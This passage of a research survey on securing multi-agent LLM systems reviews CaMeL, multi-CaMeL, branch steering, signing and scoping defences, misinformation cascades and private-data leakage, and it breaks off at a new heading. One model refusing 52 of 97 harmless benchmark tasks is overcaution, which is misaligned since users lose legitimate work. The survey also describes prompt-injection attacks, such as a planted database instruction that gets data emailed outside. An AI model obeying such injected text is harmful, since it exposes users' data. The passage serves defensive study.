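Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

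Later results are less favorable to CaMeL. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran it three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 of 48 with them on. With a second model, it also completed 18 with them on. Sixteen tasks are few, and the confidence intervals are wide, but completion dropped with both models. With the policies on, every attack in the completed runs failed.

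Garby and colleagues also found that, in some programs with conditional steps, the tracking can leave a trusted label on a value that depends on untrusted data. They propose instead a small programming language with machine-checked proofs that labels propagate correctly. A plan in this language can explicitly accept a particular piece of untrusted data, but only before the system has read any outside content. With GPT-5.2, an agent written this way completed 36 of 48 runs with its checks always on. Across three models, it resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

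In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment was listed in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Provenance tracking can't solve this, because the user did choose to let the file's contents determine the payment.

The same study separates the attacks that the plan stops from those that the policies stop. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needed a tool call that the plan for the task would never contain. Fixing the plan in advance is generally enough to stop these attacks. The other 47 needed no such call, so they are the better test of data tracking.

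Narisetty and colleagues object that researchers have tested such designs mostly on fixed sets of attacks, the same kind of testing that made the twelve broken defences look strong. They ran a small adaptive test of Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-written attack aimed at the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used one attack template and a weak open model, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

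### How secure agents form an insecure system

CaMeL was designed for a single agent with a user it can trust. In a multi-agent system, a sub-agent's "user" is another agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) proves that running CaMeL in every agent does not, in general, make the whole system secure.

An agent has control-flow integrity if its tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as descriptions of its tools. The plan may contain branches, so a tool result can determine which planned step comes next, but it can't add a step. A whole system has control-flow integrity if all its agents' actions, taken together, stay within a plan that depends only on the human user's instruction and other trusted information.

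The argument has four premises:

1. The agents form a tree. Each agent except the top one has exactly one parent, which calls it like a tool, and it treats the parent's message as its user's instruction.
2. There are at least two agents, and at least one of them has a tool that returns untrusted data.
3. For any agent and any of its tools, some instruction will make the agent call the tool and return the result.
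4. For any two of an agent's tools, some instruction will make the agent call the first and then call the second with an input that depends on the first result. The two can be the same tool, and a sub-agent counts as a tool.

The last two premises hold for almost any useful system of agents, because an orchestrator that could never use one sub-agent's findings in its request to another would have little value.

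Because the system is a tree with at least two agents, the agent with the untrusted tool has a parent or a child.

If the agent has a child agent, there is an instruction that makes it call the untrusted tool and then include the result in a message to the child. For example, the planner might read a hotel's page itself and then ask the research agent to look into "the following offer", with the page's text pasted in. The research agent treats the whole message as its user's instruction, so its privileged model reads the hotel's text and bases its plan on it.

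An agent that quarantines untrusted data can still receive that data as an instruction if its parent agent repeats it in a later message. Suppose a planner asks a research agent for a hotel's details and then sends back a follow-up question that quotes them. The research agent quarantined the hotel's text on the first request, but the same text now arrives as an instruction.

In either case an agent's plan depends on untrusted data, so the system lacks control-flow integrity even though each of its agents has it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure boundary laundering.

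The proof needs a fairly strong reading of "depends", in which the text of the tool result itself has to enter the parent's message. If a tool result only decided which of two prewritten messages the parent sent, that would not count as a violation in the paper. The proof also shows only that some user instruction creates the vulnerability, not how often ordinary requests do or how often a model that reads the text will obey it.

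The researchers demonstrated this in practice with an orchestrator and two sub-agents, one that queried a database and one that sent emails and Slack messages. They ran CaMeL on all three with GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address as well. The orchestrator and the database agent followed the same plans as they did without the attack. But the orchestrator included the summary in its message to the messaging agent, which then wrote a plan with an extra step and emailed the data to the outside address.

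Running CaMeL on each agent still helps. It stopped OMNI-LEAK, an attack that has to hijack the database agent itself, in all five trials.

### Multi-CaMeL's two channels

Multi-CaMeL, the fix that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, splits every call to a sub-agent into a message in ordinary language, which the sub-agent's privileged model reads, and a set of named variables, which it doesn't. In the travel system, the planner's message might be "Reserve the hotel in the variable `hotel`", and that variable would hold the research agent's findings. The vendor agent plans from the message alone, and its program fetches the variable when it runs.

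The parent is instructed to put any tool output into the variables. A model could ignore this instruction, so the interpreter enforces it by blocking any call whose message depends on tool output. The interpreter also keeps each variable's capabilities attached as the variable moves between agents, so a policy about who may read the traveller's passport number can still apply two agents later.

The guarantee follows because the top agent's plan depends only on the user's request. Its messages to its sub-agents therefore contain no untrusted text, so their plans don't depend on untrusted text either. The same holds for every agent further down the tree, so the attacker has no influence on the combined plan.

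### Results on MultiAgentDojo

To measure this, the researchers adapted AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo. They divided the tools in each of its four areas among two to four sub-agents and added an orchestrator. For example, the travel area has separate agents for hotels, restaurants and car rental, and an assistant for flights, email and the calendar. Pairing every user task with every attack goal in its area gives 949 attacked runs for each model and configuration. The researchers also ran the 97 user tasks without attacks to measure how much useful work the system still does.

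All figures below are percentages. "CaMeL" means CaMeL on each agent separately.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
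| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 67.6 | 44.1 | 35.5 |

Nearly all of the security gain comes from putting CaMeL on each agent. The remaining 0.2% is about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, all of them boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped these too. But AgentDojo's attack goals come from a single-agent benchmark, so the low figure doesn't show that boundary laundering would be rare against an attacker who knew how the system was built.

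The 12.9% average mostly reflects two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without a defence, so this benchmark can't show whether CaMeL makes it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks succeed against all the leading models. Even where the measured rate is zero, the 95% confidence interval for each model extends to 0.4%, based on 949 runs.

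GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed over a third fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL than with separate CaMeL. With multi-CaMeL, GPT-4.1 completed less than a third as many tasks as it did undefended. The paper describes the further drop in completed tasks from separate CaMeL to multi-CaMeL as generally modest, which is fair for Fable 5 and perhaps for GPT-5.5, but not for GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Fable 5's figures are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. The researchers suspect it did so because it associated the benchmark with attacks. It completed 69.1% of all tasks undefended, so it must have refused some of the 52 in only one or two of the configurations. Of the 45 tasks it never refused, it completed 91.1% undefended and 84.4% with either form of CaMeL.

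The paper also reports task completion on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator and four sub-agents answer questions about industrial equipment. On 112 tasks, the completion rate with multi-CaMeL was on average 3.2 percentage points lower than with separate CaMeL, and 0.85 points lower on the two strongest models. The paper notes that the two systems' confidence intervals overlap on every model, but overlapping intervals can hide a real difference. GPT-4.1 completed 64.3% of tasks with separate CaMeL and 48.2% with multi-CaMeL, a gap that would arise by chance in about one in 70 comparisons of this size.

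Most of the lost tasks failed because the agents had to plan before seeing any data. If a hotel is full, an ordinary agent can decide to try the one next door, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. Sub-agents also sometimes returned data for a slightly different item or period than the parent had asked for, and the parent's program continued without detecting the mismatch. Stronger models write programs that allow for more of these problems, which probably explains why they lose fewer tasks.

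### What multi-CaMeL leaves open

The guarantee covers only agents arranged in a tree. In Gosmar and Dahl's travel system, all three agents post to one channel, so no agent is another's parent and no call separates instructions from data. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest a general principle for such systems, that information should never become more trusted by passing from one agent to another, but they leave the design and proof to future work. Their software also inherits the tracking gaps that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter, so it may not enforce the rule about messages in every program.

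They ran all their tests with CaMeL's data policies off. This was reasonable for a study of control flow, but the results don't cover the false email address on the hotel's page. Multi-CaMeL would pass that address to an email agent in a variable, correctly labelled as untrusted, and without a policy the agent would use it. The banking reruns suggest that switching policies on could make many more tasks fail.

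Untrusted data can also still determine which branch of a plan runs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) named this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. For example, a planner's program might book a $540 flight if seats are available and otherwise book the next flight at any price. A dishonest vendor agent can trigger the second booking by falsely reporting that the first flight is full. The agent adds nothing to the plan, and control-flow integrity still holds.

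In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested branch steering on single agents that operate a computer through its screen. Across 74 attack set-ups, it succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against one built like CaMeL. Fixing the plan in advance therefore gave almost no protection against these attacks.

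Screen-based agents are especially exposed because their plans need branches for pop-ups, login pages and failed clicks. Foerster and colleagues counted about 40 branches in an average plan for these agents, compared with fewer than four in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. Agents that exchange structured messages may give an attacker fewer branches to choose from, but nobody has measured how often attacks on them succeed.

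Zingrillo and colleagues propose a defence, COBRA, that limits which sites each branch may contact, which tools it may use and what values it may send. COBRA sets these limits before the agent reads anything untrusted, and separate software checks every outgoing request against them. It stopped all the attacks in their benchmark and kept 97% of performance on harmless tasks. COBRA doesn't check whether the flight is really full, but it would keep the fallback booking within a price the traveller has allowed if the planner wrote that limit down.

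### Signed messages, sanitised boundaries and scoped tools

Most existing systems don't use anything like CaMeL, and rebuilding them around it would take a lot of work. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested defences that don't change the agents' basic design. Their system processed financial documents with six agents (an orchestrator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output). They listed 14 attack vectors in four categories: user input, tool outputs, messages between agents, and manipulation of the orchestrator's coordination.

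They then added four defences:

- Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature to each message, with a record of which agents contributed to it. The receiving agent rejects messages without a valid signature.
- Sanitising checks every message that enters or leaves an agent for the right format, a reasonable length and text that looks like an instruction.
- Scoped tools give each agent access only to the tools its role requires, enforced by software outside the model.
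- Anomaly detection uses a monitoring agent to look for unusual patterns of communication.

The table gives the attack success rate in each category, in percent:

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Agent messages | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| With message signing | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| With sanitising | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
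| With scoped tools | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| With anomaly detection | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| With all four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Paul and Nandy report an overall reduction from 31.2% to 4.2%. The 31.2% is the average of the four categories, weighted by the number of vectors in each. The same calculation on the last row gives 3.2%, not 4.2%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Some of the rates also don't fit the stated sample. With 50 attempts on each of four vectors, a category's rate should be a multiple of 0.5%, but 4.6% and 1.2% are not.

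The most puzzling result is that signing reduced attacks through agent messages by 91%, while sanitising, which inspects the contents of those messages, had no effect on these attacks. Like Lee and Tiwari's tags, a signature shows who sent a message but not whether its contents are safe, and an agent that has obeyed an injection still signs with its own valid key. The attacker in this study controlled only the content that agents read, not the agents themselves, so many of the injected messages should have carried genuine signatures. The record of contributors may explain some of the reduction, but the paper doesn't test it separately.

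Signatures can be useful in a more limited way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that authenticated provenance could help decide how far to trust outside material. For example, an agent might be allowed to follow signed documentation from a known maintainer but not an anonymous web page. The signature supports a rule about the source without certifying the message itself.

The tests used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. For each vector, the researchers reported the result for the model that did worst, so the starting rates are a pessimistic estimate even for those models. But they refined their attacks to get past the system prompts, not the four defences, and they acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope, so neither 4.2% nor 3.2% is comparable with the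 rates on MultiAgentDojo.

They give no figure for completed tasks, but they report that the sanitiser's classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless messages and that a typical job involves 15 messages between agents. If those errors are independent, about 30% of harmless jobs would have at least one message flagged (1 − 0.977<sup>15</sup> ≈ 0.29). Whether that ruins the job depends on what the system does with a flagged message. The delay of 225 milliseconds on a job of 4.8 seconds is less of a concern.

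Scoped tools depend less than the other three defences on anyone recognising an attack. An agent without a booking tool can't book anything, whatever it has read, and in these tests no agent managed to use a tool outside its role. But scoped tools would not have stopped the hotel's attack on the travel system, because the research agent only had to ask the planner to book.

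## False claims that spread through a group of agents

An agent can follow only legitimate instructions and still do harm by acting on a false claim. Suppose the vendor agent posts that its hotel is five minutes' walk from Times Square, when it is an hour away by train, and the planner books it. Separating instructions from data doesn't prevent this. Under multi-CaMeL, for example, the planner's program would receive the false distance as a labelled variable, compare it with the distances of other hotels, and choose the wrong hotel. Multi-CaMeL wouldn't stop this because it protects the choice of steps, and the traveller wanted all of these steps.

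### When a hallucination counts as an attack

A false belief can enter a group of agents in four ways:

- An agent makes its own error, for example about a museum's opening hours.
- An attacker induces an error, for example by asking about a festival that doesn't exist.
- An attacker plants a claim. The vendor agent gives a false location for its hotel.
- An attacker selects true statements that mislead. The vendor agent posts that two nearby hotels are full, that a convention starts on Friday and that its own hotel still has rooms. The planner concludes that Midtown is almost sold out, although forty other hotels have space.

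*Lying with Truths* (2026) defines misleading with true statements as presenting evidence that is accurate piece by piece but as a whole makes a false conclusion more believable than the true one. A later study of the technique, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), distinguishes between whether each fragment is true, what the fragments jointly support, and what the agent accepts. Although nobody posted anything false, the planner's conclusion about Midtown is a hallucination in the sense used here because nothing supports it.

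One argument for calling hallucination an attack family is that the planner that receives a false claim can't tell an innocent mistake from a planted one, and both lead to the same bad plan. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm among agents that were not trying to deceive. A false passage relevant to the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant or empty passages usually lowered it by at most 6.

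Attackers already use AI assistants to spread false claims. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which paid services filled the web with articles promoting a smart wristband that didn't exist. Several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice. A survey, *LLM agents security duality* (2026), lists the spread of false knowledge alongside malicious prompts as a serious threat to multi-agent systems.

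One objection to the term "hallucination attack" is that security is about adversaries. When a model gets a date wrong by itself, no attacker caused the mistake, and developers should treat it like any other fault, by improving the model and checking its output. The label can also make statistics misleading, because a monitor that caught many accidental mistakes but few planted claims could still have high recall on "hallucination attacks".

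Defenders of the label can reply that an attacker only has to supply the kind of error that the system already mishandles. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take this view in *From Spark to Fire*. They aim to protect the group's shared conclusion, and model accidental and deliberate errors as two ways of starting the same process. The adversary has the advantage of choosing the error's content and where it enters.

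There is good reason to treat the acceptance of unchecked claims as a security weakness, but a false statement is an attack only when someone induces the error, plants it or selects evidence to produce it. An agent's own error is better described as a reliability fault. Experiments without an attacker therefore measure reliability, and their results may not carry over to planted claims.

### How one claim becomes a consensus

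Suppose the research agent reads an outdated web page about the museum:

1. It posts that the museum opens on Mondays. The claim is now part of the text that the planner and the vendor agent read.
2. The planner puts the museum in Monday's itinerary. The itinerary gives the time of the visit and leaves out the web page.
3. The vendor agent reads the itinerary and offers a bundle of Monday museum tickets.
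4. The planner asks the research agent to check the plan. The research agent sees that both other agents expect the museum to be open, and confirms it.

Three agents now agree, but their only evidence is one old page. The planner can't discover this because the claim's source was dropped at the second step.

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, studied this process in detail. They gave groups of five agents 120 stories about an object that characters moved from place to place. No agent saw every move, but the group could work out the object's final location by pooling what its members had seen. Each story had one version in which every agent was honest and another in which an agent that had seen the last move lied about it.

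The other four agents reached a correct majority in 72.5% of honest runs and 14.2% of runs with a liar. A second witness had seen the last move and always reported it truthfully. By the final round, the three remaining agents endorsed the liar's account in 70.7% of their statements and the honest witness's in 25.4%. Among agents whose statements drew on only one of the two accounts, the false one had passed through an average of 2.66 hand-offs and the true one through 1.33.

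A false claim can keep misleading a group after the agent that made it has left. In a test on GPT-5.5, a lying witness gave its testimony and then left. The remaining agents found the truth in about 31% of runs, compared with 77.5% when the same witness left without giving any evidence. Honest agents kept repeating the false account to one another.

Poor reasoning is only part of the explanation. In a third of the stories, the liar invented an extra move after the real last one. The honest witness may have had no way to rule this out, and the lie did the most damage in these stories. Discussion also reinforced whichever answer the group already favoured. Three rounds of discussion raised the rate of correct majorities by 10.8 points in honest groups and the rate of wrong majorities by 15.8 points in deceived ones.

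Yu and colleagues gave conversing agents a lasting record in the form of a simulated web, which they could search and publish articles on. In the main experiments, one agent promoted an invented claim to five honest agents over ten rounds. The agents also exchanged messages and kept private memories. An honest agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it, which others could then find and treat as evidence.

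Models accepted 0% to 9.1% of the 540 claims when the researchers simply asked about them. After ten rounds, honest agents accepted 33.7% to 96.0%, depending on the model and the topology. Across three topologies, acceptance averaged 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 50.4% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B, an open model. When the researchers silenced the promoter halfway through, acceptance in the two small models they tested changed by less than one percentage point over the remaining rounds.

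These figures probably overstate the effect of conversation. Agents asked the question directly had no search results, whereas agents in the group could find the promoter's articles on a web where nothing else mentioned the invented thing. Acceptance stayed high even when honest agents published nothing, and the topology made little difference for most models. The planted articles may account for much of the acceptance, as they did for the wristband.

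### Chains that reduce errors

An amplification factor measures whether errors grow or shrink as agents work. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, define it for a chain of agents as the hallucination score of the last answer divided by that of the first:

*A* = *H*<sub>last</sub> / *H*<sub>first</sub>

Errors grow if *A* is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. To calculate *H*, the researchers split an answer into single factual claims, score each from 0 (supported) to 1 (unsupported), and average the scores. Each score combines the claim's similarity to reference facts with a language model's judgement, so an *H* of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of the claims are false.

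The experiment used 500 chains of agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Half the chains had two agents and half had three. Each agent wrote a new answer after receiving the question and all the earlier answers. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, or 0.644 times its starting value. In the two-agent chains, it fell to 0.84 times its starting value.

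Factual accuracy, a separate measure of agreement with the reference facts, also fell in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. The researchers explain how both could happen by following individual claims from one agent to the next. Of these claims, 35.2% became correct and 19.4% became less wrong, but agents also deleted 11.4% and distorted or needlessly removed another 3.8% that had been right.

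An agent can improve the score by deleting false claims without correcting any. If an answer makes ten claims and four are completely false, it scores 0.4. If the next agent deletes two of the false claims, the score falls to 0.25. If it also deletes some accurate details, the traveller gets a safer but less detailed itinerary.

The factor of 0.64 also reflects differences between the models, not only the effect of passing an answer along. GPT-5.3's average score over all its answers, 0.418, equals the average for the first position, and LLaMA-3-70B's average, 0.272, equals the score for the third. Evidently, the model with the worst score always went first in the main runs, and the model with the best score always went last in the three-agent chains. In a separate test of different orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, about a fifth below the same model's score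 in the first position. The reduction in the headline result was more than a third, so refinement helped, but by less than that result suggests.

None of these chains faced an attacker. The paper also describes a test with deliberately inserted errors but gives no results for it.

### Groups under attack

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) tested groups of six agents on 1,317 factual questions and found that errors grew mostly when someone was trying to spread them. In each group, two agents ran on GPT-5.3, two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two on Qwen3.8-Max. Over five rounds, each agent read its neighbours' latest answers and revised its own. In a seeded attack, one compromised agent introduced false claims in the first round. In a coordinated attack, two compromised agents made matching false claims. A third attack corrupted the verifier, a tool for checking claims,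 so that it tended to accept false ones.

The amplification factor in this study compares rounds instead of agents. It is the six agents' total hallucination rate in the last round divided by their total in the first. Jamshidi also uses a reproduction number, an idea borrowed from the study of epidemics, to estimate how many further adoptions each false claim leads to. If *P*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the probability that agent *i* adopts a claim from agent *j*, then for *N* agents

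*R* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *P*<sub>*ij*</sub>

If six agents all read one another and each adopts a given neighbour's claim with probability 0.1, *R* is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and false claims should die out. If the probability is 0.3, *R* is 1.5, and they should spread.

| Condition | Amplification factor | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Coordinated attack | 1.12 | 0.81 |
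| Seeded attack | 1.28 | 1.04 |
| Corrupted verifier | 1.45 | 1.21 |

Two coordinating agents did less damage than one, but they also introduced fewer false claims (2,185 against 2,720), so the comparison isn't a fair test of coordination. Across attacks, the factor also varied with how the agents were connected. It was 1.18 when they formed a ring, 1.37 when they all read one another, and 1.45 when a few well-connected agents linked the rest.

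The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the exact values. The study's round-by-round rates for the seeded attack rise from 0.082 to 0.146, a factor of 1.78, not 1.28. Another table lists the reproduction number without an attack as 0.04. A reproduction number below 1 also didn't guarantee that errors would shrink, since they grew by 12% in the coordinated attack with *R* at 0.81. The formula counts claims that agents pick up from one another, but not new ones that attackers or models keep adding.

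Jamshidi's defence gives less weight to agents that have recently made false claims, checks claims against an external source, and disconnects an agent whose hallucination rate gets too high. Together, these measures reduced the hallucination rate under attack from 11.8% to 7.2% and raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.7%. External checking helped most, reducing the hallucination rate to 8.9% by itself. But when Jamshidi randomly altered 30% of the checker's verdicts, the hallucination rate with the full defence was 11.9%, no better than with no defence.

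### How one error takes over a workflow

Xie and colleagues followed a single false claim instead of an average over many. Their model gives each agent *i* a probability *s*<sub>*i*</sub> of relying on the claim in round *t*, and updates it as follows:

*s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) + (1 − *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*)) × [1 − Π<sub>*j*</sub> (1 − *β* *s*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*))]

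The first term covers an agent that already relies on the claim and continues to unless it recovers, which it does with probability *δ*. The second covers an agent that doesn't yet rely on the claim but starts to if at least one agent whose messages it reads passes it on. Each such agent *j* that relies on the claim passes it on with probability *β*.

For groups in which agents broadcast to one another, the best fit for *β* was 0.37. If only the vendor agent repeats a claim, the planner adopts it with probability 37%. If the research agent repeats it too, the probability is 1 − 0.63<sup>2</sup> ≈ 60%, even if both agents took it from the same web page. The best fit for *δ* was between 0 and 0.025 in every topology, so agents rarely dropped the claim after adopting it.

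The model predicts that a rare claim will grow if *βρ* > *δ*, where *ρ* is the largest eigenvalue of the table of who reads whom. For *N* agents in a shared channel, *ρ* is *N* − 1, so it is 2 in the three-agent travel system. If the planner were an orchestrator with two sub-agents, *ρ* would be √2 ≈ 1.4. In a one-way chain, *ρ* is 0, so the condition predicts no growth, although a claim can still pass down the whole chain. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic, not a guarantee, which seems right.

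They then tested six widely used agent frameworks by placing an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's system prompt. On five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and reviewer roles didn't reliably stop it from spreading. On the two frameworks with a central agent, an error that started with that agent reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached only 9.7% of agents on one framework and 15.9% on the other.

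The researchers use this notice to simulate errors that agents make by themselves. Models learn to give the system prompt more weight than anything else they read, so the notice carries more authority than, for example, a research agent's mistaken post about a museum would.

In a separate test, an attacker could send messages but could not access system prompts. A plainly stated false claim corrupted the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in all but one setting. When the attacker disguised the claim as a legitimate message, it did so in 77% to 100% of runs on five frameworks and in 32% to 52% on the sixth. Apparent authority therefore mattered more than the claim itself. Some of the claims were about what the task required, and a false claim of that kind works much like an injected instruction.

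### Why the results point in different directions

Jamshidi's six-agent study offers the clearest comparison, because similar groups slightly reduced errors when nobody attacked them and increased errors when someone did. This agrees with both *Hallucination Cascade*, where chains of agents improved, and *From Spark to Fire*, where an error spread. Those two papers differ in at least three ways besides the attack.

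An agent can correct another's false claim only if it has the information to recognize the error. A second model can often use its training to spot a mistake about photosynthesis, but it can't check which data source a company uses or how far a particular hotel is from Times Square without looking it up. Attackers can deliberately choose claims that other agents can't check, whereas a model's own errors occur in both kinds of claim.

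The agents also had different jobs. Those in the improving chains all answered the same question, so each could replace the earlier answers, whereas agents in a workflow build on earlier output. If the planner has already chosen restaurants near the hotel and booked a train to it, correcting the hotel's location would undo those decisions too. Xie and colleagues found that a correction at step 2 came after an average of one round of contaminated work, and a correction at step 6 after 3.9 rounds. These averages measure how much work a late correction has to undo, not whether agents would accept it.

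The measures differ as well, because a low amplification factor is weak evidence that a group resists planted claims. Suppose the travel agents start with 20 false claims and correct 18 of them. If the total number of claims stays the same, the amplification factor is 0.1, which looks excellent. But if one of the remaining two is the vendor's false hotel location, the attack has succeeded.

### Checking claims against sources

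Looking facts up improves accuracy more than adding agents does, at least on general knowledge. In *Hallucination Cascade*, a single agent that consulted retrieved documents was more accurate than the three-agent chain (0.815 against 0.769). But the chain had a lower hallucination score (0.272 against 0.352), partly because of the deletions.

But a check is only as good as its source. Yu and colleagues tested two precautions and two corrections. The precautions, a reminder and official labels, applied from the start. The corrections, refuting articles and a message to every agent, came only after the promoter of the false claim had gone silent, with its articles still on the simulated web. The results appear to come from Qwen3-8B, a small model:

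| Remedy | Honest agents that accept the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Remind agents to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% |
| Label the original web pages as official | 83.4% |
| Publish articles that refute the claim | 57.1% |
| Send a correction to every agent | 27.8% |

The official labels probably achieved so little because the official pages didn't mention the invented thing, and so didn't contradict the claim. The two remedies that worked best both require already knowing that the claim is false. In the travel system, a mapping service could settle the hotel's location, but no service can confirm that a vendor's "special rate" is really special. A Sentinel Agent that watches the channel for hallucinations would need the same outside sources.

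Warnings may work better when they are specific. Becker and colleagues added one sentence saying that a passage might be unreliable, which recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when agents voted and did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. The general reminder in Yu and colleagues' test gained less than 5 points. The two tests also used different models and tasks, so the wording may not explain the difference.

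### Tracing each claim's origin

Tracing lets an agent count sources instead of messages. If tracing showed that all three posts about the museum originated from one page, the planner could treat them as one piece of evidence. Yan and colleagues recommend that systems distinguish first-hand evidence from repetition and check whether sources are independent.

Xie and colleagues built a software layer that does part of the job. It intercepts each message, splits it into single claims, and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that the record supports and returns contradictory ones to the sender with the conflicting evidence. In its fastest mode, it forwards uncertain claims with a warning tag. In its strictest mode, it first checks every uncertain claim against a knowledge base. The researchers compared it with self-reflection, in which each agent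 reviews its own message before sending it:

| Defence | Usable, uncorrupted results | Tokens per such result | Seconds per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Tracing, fastest mode | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Tracing, balanced mode | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Tracing, strictest mode | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

These figures are averages over three frameworks and three ways of presenting the false claim. In the worst combination of framework and presentation, the fastest mode produced a usable result in only 58% of runs. A filter applied to whole messages kept the false claim out of 79% of final results, but only 11% of tasks ended with a usable result, which suggests that removing single claims disrupts the work much less.

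Blocking was essential to the defence. When the researchers kept detection on but switched blocking off, only 3.1% of runs escaped corruption, compared with 2.2% without any defence. The main uncertainty is how well the layer would work elsewhere, because the researchers built the knowledge base themselves and their attackers didn't adapt to the defence.

A claim's origin also doesn't show whether it is true. The planner could trace the hotel's false location to the vendor agent and would still need to decide whether to believe it. Tracing helps even less when an attacker selects true statements to mislead, since each one passes a fact-check. The monitor in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* therefore accepts a conclusion only if it must follow from a single accurate post. This rule would reject the conclusion that Midtown is almost sold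 out. It would also reject many sound conclusions, such as a trip's total cost, which the planner gets by adding a fare from one post to a room rate from another.

### Debate and voting

Voting reduces errors when agents make them independently. If each of three agents has a 20% chance of giving the same wrong answer, a majority will be wrong with probability 3 × 0.2<sup>2</sup> × 0.8 + 0.2<sup>3</sup> ≈ 10%. If all three rely on the same web page, and the page has a 20% chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong 20% of the time. The agents also agree unanimously, so their answer looks more convincing than the page did.

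Agents that run on the same model can share its blind spots, but using different models isn't enough if they all read the same false claims. Among the groups Jamshidi tested under attack without a defence, six DeepSeek agents had a hallucination rate of 8.8%, six Qwen agents 10.4% and six GPT-5.3 agents 14.8%. The mixed group's rate was 11.8%, slightly above the average of those three.

Becker and colleagues compared debate, in which three agents discuss a question before deciding, with a simple majority vote among three agents that answer separately. They gave a false passage to the same number of agents in both setups. When one of the three agents had read it, debate was never significantly better than voting. On questions of moral judgement, debate was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded agents that would otherwise have outvoted it.

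When two or all three agents had read the false passage, debate did up to 24 points better than voting, though one of the three models benefited on only some tasks. An operator can't easily use this result to choose between debate and voting, because the better choice depends on how many agents have already accepted a false claim.

When Yan and colleagues added three observers with no first-hand evidence to the discussions that included a liar, the agents became more cautious but not more accurate. Wrong majorities fell by 90%, but correct majorities also fell, and more groups ended undecided. For a traveller about to pay for a hotel, an undecided group is still better than a confidently wrong one, provided the system then asks the traveller instead of booking anyway.

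## Private data shared too widely inside the system

Even without an attack, an agent can also do harm by passing true information to other agents that don't need it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to a verification agent while arranging an appointment. The scheduling agent then sent the user a clean confirmation that would pass any check of the system's replies.

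### Exposure, leakage and harm

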